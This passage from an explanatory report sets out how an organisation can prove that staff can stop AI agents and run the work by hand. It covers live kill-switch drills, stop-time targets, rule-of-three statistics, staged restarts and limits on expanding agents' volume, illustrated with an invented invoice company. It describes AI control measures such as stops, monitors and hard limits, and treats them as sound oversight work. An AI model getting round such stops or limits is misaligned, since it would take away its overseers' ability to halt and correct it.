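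*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows that tests that count only repeated actions can miss another kind of failure. Xu built several versions of a system that carries out agents' actions, such as updating a support ticket, and interrupted them with crashes and repeated requests. The simpler versions repeated an action in 117 of 200 tests, and the full version never did. Xu then removed only the step in which the system, after a crash, checks with the other system what happened. This version still repeated nothing, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed an action, it could not determine whether the action had taken effect.

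The full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. On the slower of Xu's two computers, it still handled three actions a second, nine times the rate the invoice company needs. A more serious drawback was that it could not mark an action complete without saved evidence. When Xu made it fail to save evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

### Drills on the live system

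A test copy always differs somewhat from the live system. It may lack a forgotten second route to the bank, for example, or a tired supervisor. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, which describes how software engineers test systems by deliberately breaking them, therefore states a strong preference for experiments on live systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering to Netflix and applies it to AI agents.

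Google has run disaster drills since 2006, according to *Google DiRT*. Some are unannounced, and the company keeps key experts and leaders from taking part. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's own account, describes a simulated earthquake in which staff shut down a data centre near headquarters. The outage unexpectedly broke the login systems and locked most teams out of their computers. A system for approving business decisions switched over successfully, but everyone who could approve them was in the office the drill had cut off.

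Google's first drill also tested an emergency communications plan, but only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. Low turnout in the first drill had hidden this limit, which is a good argument against stopping after one successful drill.

The invoice company could hold a drill at three in the morning, without the clerk everyone asks for help. It could also plant an invoice that sends money to an account the company secretly owns, to see whether anyone notices. The planted invoice tests the earlier steps between a fault and the safe state, which a drill that begins with a stop order skips.

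Live drills can do harm. *Minimize Blast Radius* notes that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source, and Google's drills have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Google requires a plan for reversing each test. It excuses any service that its team already knows will fail, since breaking it would teach nothing, but a team's confidence that its service will pass is no reason to excuse it. The invoice company could start by stopping a fifth of its agents, because its clerks can handle the 240 invoices an hour that those agents process. Someone who isn't taking part in the drill should be ready to end it.

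The last test is a long period without the AI. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, the source of the 72-hour proposal, suggests recording error rates and the share of staff who have taken part in these drills. A complete 72-hour stop would leave the invoice company with 69,120 unpaid invoices, worth about $34.6 million. The company could instead give three clerks on each shift a quarter of the invoices for 72 hours. They would pay 60 invoices an hour, enough to cover the 45 urgent ones, and the agents could clear the remaining 17,280 afterwards. This would test night shifts, handovers and a growing backlog, but the company would still need a shorter stop of all its agents to test everything together.

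### What to measure

The invented company's agents pay 1,200 invoices an hour (20 a minute), averaging $500 each. Fifteen percent are urgent, and each of the 12 clerks on shift can pay 20 an hour by hand. Suitable targets might look like this:

| Measure | How to obtain it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Stop time | Time from the order to the last payment taking effect | 65 seconds or less |
| Actions that slipped through | Count of payments that took effect after the order | 22 or fewer |
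| State of in-flight work | Payments whose outcome staff still don't know after 30 minutes | None |
| Time to stable manual operation | Time until clerks pay 45 urgent invoices in each of two successive quarter-hours | One hour or less |
| False stops | Stops with no real fault behind them | Fewer than 20 a year |

The company should take the first two figures from the bank's records, not the agents' logs. Xu similarly recorded each action at the receiving end, separately from the system under test. The slowest stop matters more than the average, because one 20-minute stop can cost more than a year of quick ones. False stops are annoying, but they provide measurements without a separate test if somebody writes down the times.

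### What a clean record proves

Suppose the stop fails one time in ten. The chance that it works in 30 drills in a row is 0.9^30, or about 4%. So if all 30 of the company's drills succeed, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 10%. The general version, called the *rule of three*, is that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. After 300 drills without a failure, it is probably below 1%.

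With one failure, the company would need more drills, 46 in total, to show a failure rate below 10%. That total assumes nothing changed after the failure. If engineers repaired the stop, the earlier drills tested a different system.

Running enough drills also takes a long time. At one drill a month, 30 drills take two and a half years, and the company will probably have replaced its model by then. Weekly drills would cut that to seven months, but 300 of them would take almost six years. With automated stops in a copy of the system, at a minute each, engineers could run 300 in five hours.

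But these stops would be poor evidence if they all tested the same situation. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but used only 24 made-up cases, and warns against treating the results as hundreds of independent cases. Drills should therefore vary the time of day, the staff, the kind of fault and the load.

Automated stops also don't test how well staff handle a stop. A company with 300 clean automated stops and ten clean live drills has good evidence that the switch works, but the chance that its staff mishandle a stop could still be as high as 26%.

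### Returning to service

Restarting is often more dangerous than staying stopped. A safety digest from CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents happen five times more often during startup than in normal operation. The estimate draws on loss data from 1992, but AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin from American chemical engineers, gives reasons that still make sense: tired operators, pressure to resume production, and restarts so rare that staff have little practice.

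In 2008 an explosion killed two people at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia while staff were restarting a unit after an upgrade to its control system. The CSB found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment first, and that the operators had too little training on the new system. In an earlier accident in Mississippi, chemicals exploded in a distillation column that had been shut down for five weeks. Staff thought they had isolated the column, but leaking steam had kept heating the chemicals. The invoice company faces a milder version of this risk if it overlooks a scheduled job that starts during the shutdown.

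A safe return gives authority back in steps, each with a condition that the company has written down in advance.

| Step | What the agents may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Run on copied data, or nothing | Staff can explain the fault and how well the stop worked |
| Repair | Run on copied data | The fault no longer appears, and the stop passes its tests |
| Advice only | Suggest payments, while clerks decide independently | 3,000 suggestions in a row are correct |
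| Limited action | Pay established suppliers whose account numbers match the clerks' list | 30,000 payments in a row are correct, and a named manager approves |
| Full authority | Pay within the normal limits | Any new trigger sends the agents back to safe mode |

The first condition covers both the fault and how the stop worked. After Salem, the NRC required plants to understand fully why a reactor had shut down and how its safety equipment had responded. A review of only the cause of the February 22 shutdown could have missed the broken breakers.

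The two large numbers come from the rule of three. After 3,000 correct suggestions, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000, and after 30,000 correct payments it is probably below one in 10,000. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would allow almost three wrong payments a day at normal volume, so the company still needs its monitors.

Clerks can compare 240 suggestions an hour with their own payments, so the advice step takes 12.5 hours, and 12,000 invoices pile up in that time. If 80% of invoices qualify for the limited step, the agents then pay 960 an hour, the clerks pay the other 240, and the backlog stops growing. The agents reach 30,000 payments in about 31 hours.

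With full authority restored, the agents could clear the 12,000 waiting invoices in 20 hours without exceeding their hard limit of 30 payments a minute. Raising the limit to finish sooner would go against CSB's warning not to bypass critical safety devices during startups, because the limit is such a device.

Sometimes nobody can find a single cause. The NRC's early investigation of the Salem breakers found several causes that may have combined, of which wear was the most probable. The NRC was prepared to accept a restart with new parts, further tests and regular checks. A company that can't explain why its model misbehaved could replace the model and add a limit that would block the same harm regardless of the cause. If it can do neither, it should be more reluctant to restart.

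### Repeated stops and early restarts

An intermittent fault can send a system in and out of safe mode all night. If the invoice company stopped its agents at four alarms in ten minutes and restored them as soon as the count fell to three, a borderline fault would stop and restart them repeatedly. Each stop leaves about 40 payments in progress for the clerks to settle, so five stops would leave about 200.

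The condition for leaving safe mode should therefore be much stricter than the one for entering it. A second stop for the same reason within a week could send the agents to a more restricted level, and a third could keep them there until engineers find the cause. How many repeats are acceptable depends on how disruptive each handover is. Insulin pump users, for example, cope with dozens of handovers a year.

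Managers will want to skip steps because every hour in safe mode adds 960 late invoices worth $480,000, while another fault is only a possibility. OpenAI restarted its tests too soon after the July 5 incident. Salem's owners paid an $850,000 fine, then the largest the NRC had imposed, for running the reactor with broken safety equipment.

Written conditions help, because a manager then has to break a rule openly instead of making a hopeful guess. It also helps if someone rested makes the decision, rather than the supervisor who has just worked through the night. If the backlog is urgent, bringing in more clerks is better than shortening the tests.

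### Deciding whether to expand

Organisations should use the same measurements to decide how much more work the AI may take on. The thresholds below are invented starting points, and each organisation should set its own.

| Measurement | Proceed | Proceed with limits | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice, decide and stop | Under half the time to serious harm at the new volume | Between half and all of it | Longer than the time to serious harm |
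| Drill record since the last major change | 30 or more varied live drills, no failures | 10 to 29, no failures | Fewer than 10, or a failure since then |
| Manual capacity at the new volume | Covers urgent work with a quarter to spare | Just covers urgent work | Falls short |
| Fleet-wide effects | A stop of every agent has worked at about the new volume | It has worked at three-quarters of the new volume or more | Nobody has tried it near that volume, or it failed |

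The decision depends on the worst row, because a quick stop doesn't make up for clerks who can't cope. "With limits" might mean adding only established suppliers and returning to the old volume if a drill fails. Approval should lapse when the company changes its model.

Suppose the invoice company wants to triple its volume. Its monitor can take five minutes to detect a fault, the supervisor needs one minute to decide, and the longest stop takes 65 seconds, for a total of 7 minutes 5 seconds. The company has held 12 live drills without a failure, including one that stopped all its agents at today's volume. It counts a loss of $100,000 as serious harm and assumes that, in the worst case, a fault diverts every payment.

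| | 1,600 invoices an hour | 3,600 invoices an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time to serious harm | 7 minutes 30 seconds: limits | 3 minutes 20 seconds: hold |
| Drill record | 12 without a failure: limits | 12 without a failure: limits |
| Manual capacity | 240 for 240 urgent invoices: limits | 240 for 540 urgent invoices: hold |
| Full stop tested | At three-quarters of the volume: limits | At a third of the volume: hold |
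| **Decision** | **Proceed with limits** | **Hold** |

The company can therefore grow by a third but not triple. The main obstacles are the slow monitor and the shortage of clerks, which would remain even if the kill switch worked instantly. Checking every minute and stopping the agents automatically would cut the response time to about two minutes. Paying invoices further ahead of their due dates would let the same 12 clerks keep up. The company could then go to 1,600, 2,100, 2,800 and finally 3,600 an hour, stopping every agent at each level before moving to the next.

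### When the full version costs too much

If a 30-minute stop costs the invoice company $2,000, 30 live drills cost $60,000, plus the engineers' time and the savings the company gives up while it waits to expand. One hour of misdirected payments could cost $600,000, so the drills are probably worth it. A reader of *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* asked for this kind of cost-benefit comparison, and its author expected the answer to vary by sector.

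Monthly drills can cost more than they save for an agent that sends a small shop's newsletter. Suppose the agent makes one bad mistake a year, which costs $300 in lost customers. If each drill costs $150 in staff time, monthly drills cost $1,800 a year to prevent at most $300 of harm. A rule requiring them would mostly lead the shop to falsify its paperwork or not use the agent.

Process safety has a similar gap at the bottom. Wood, in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, notes that engineers have well-established standards for equipment that must reduce a risk at least tenfold, but very little guidance for equipment that contributes less. A lighter version for low-stakes AI could have four parts:

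- Write down everything the agent can change and the most it could plausibly cost in a day.
- Cap its spending and the number of messages it can send.
- Switch it off after each change to its tools or permissions, and check that nothing more goes out.
- Have somebody do its job by hand once a year.

This would take the shop a few hours a year. The first item is the weak point because people misjudge what an agent can do, as PocketOS did with its access token. The shop should therefore stop using the lighter version as soon as the agent can spend significant sums, delete records that have no backup, or access other people's private data.
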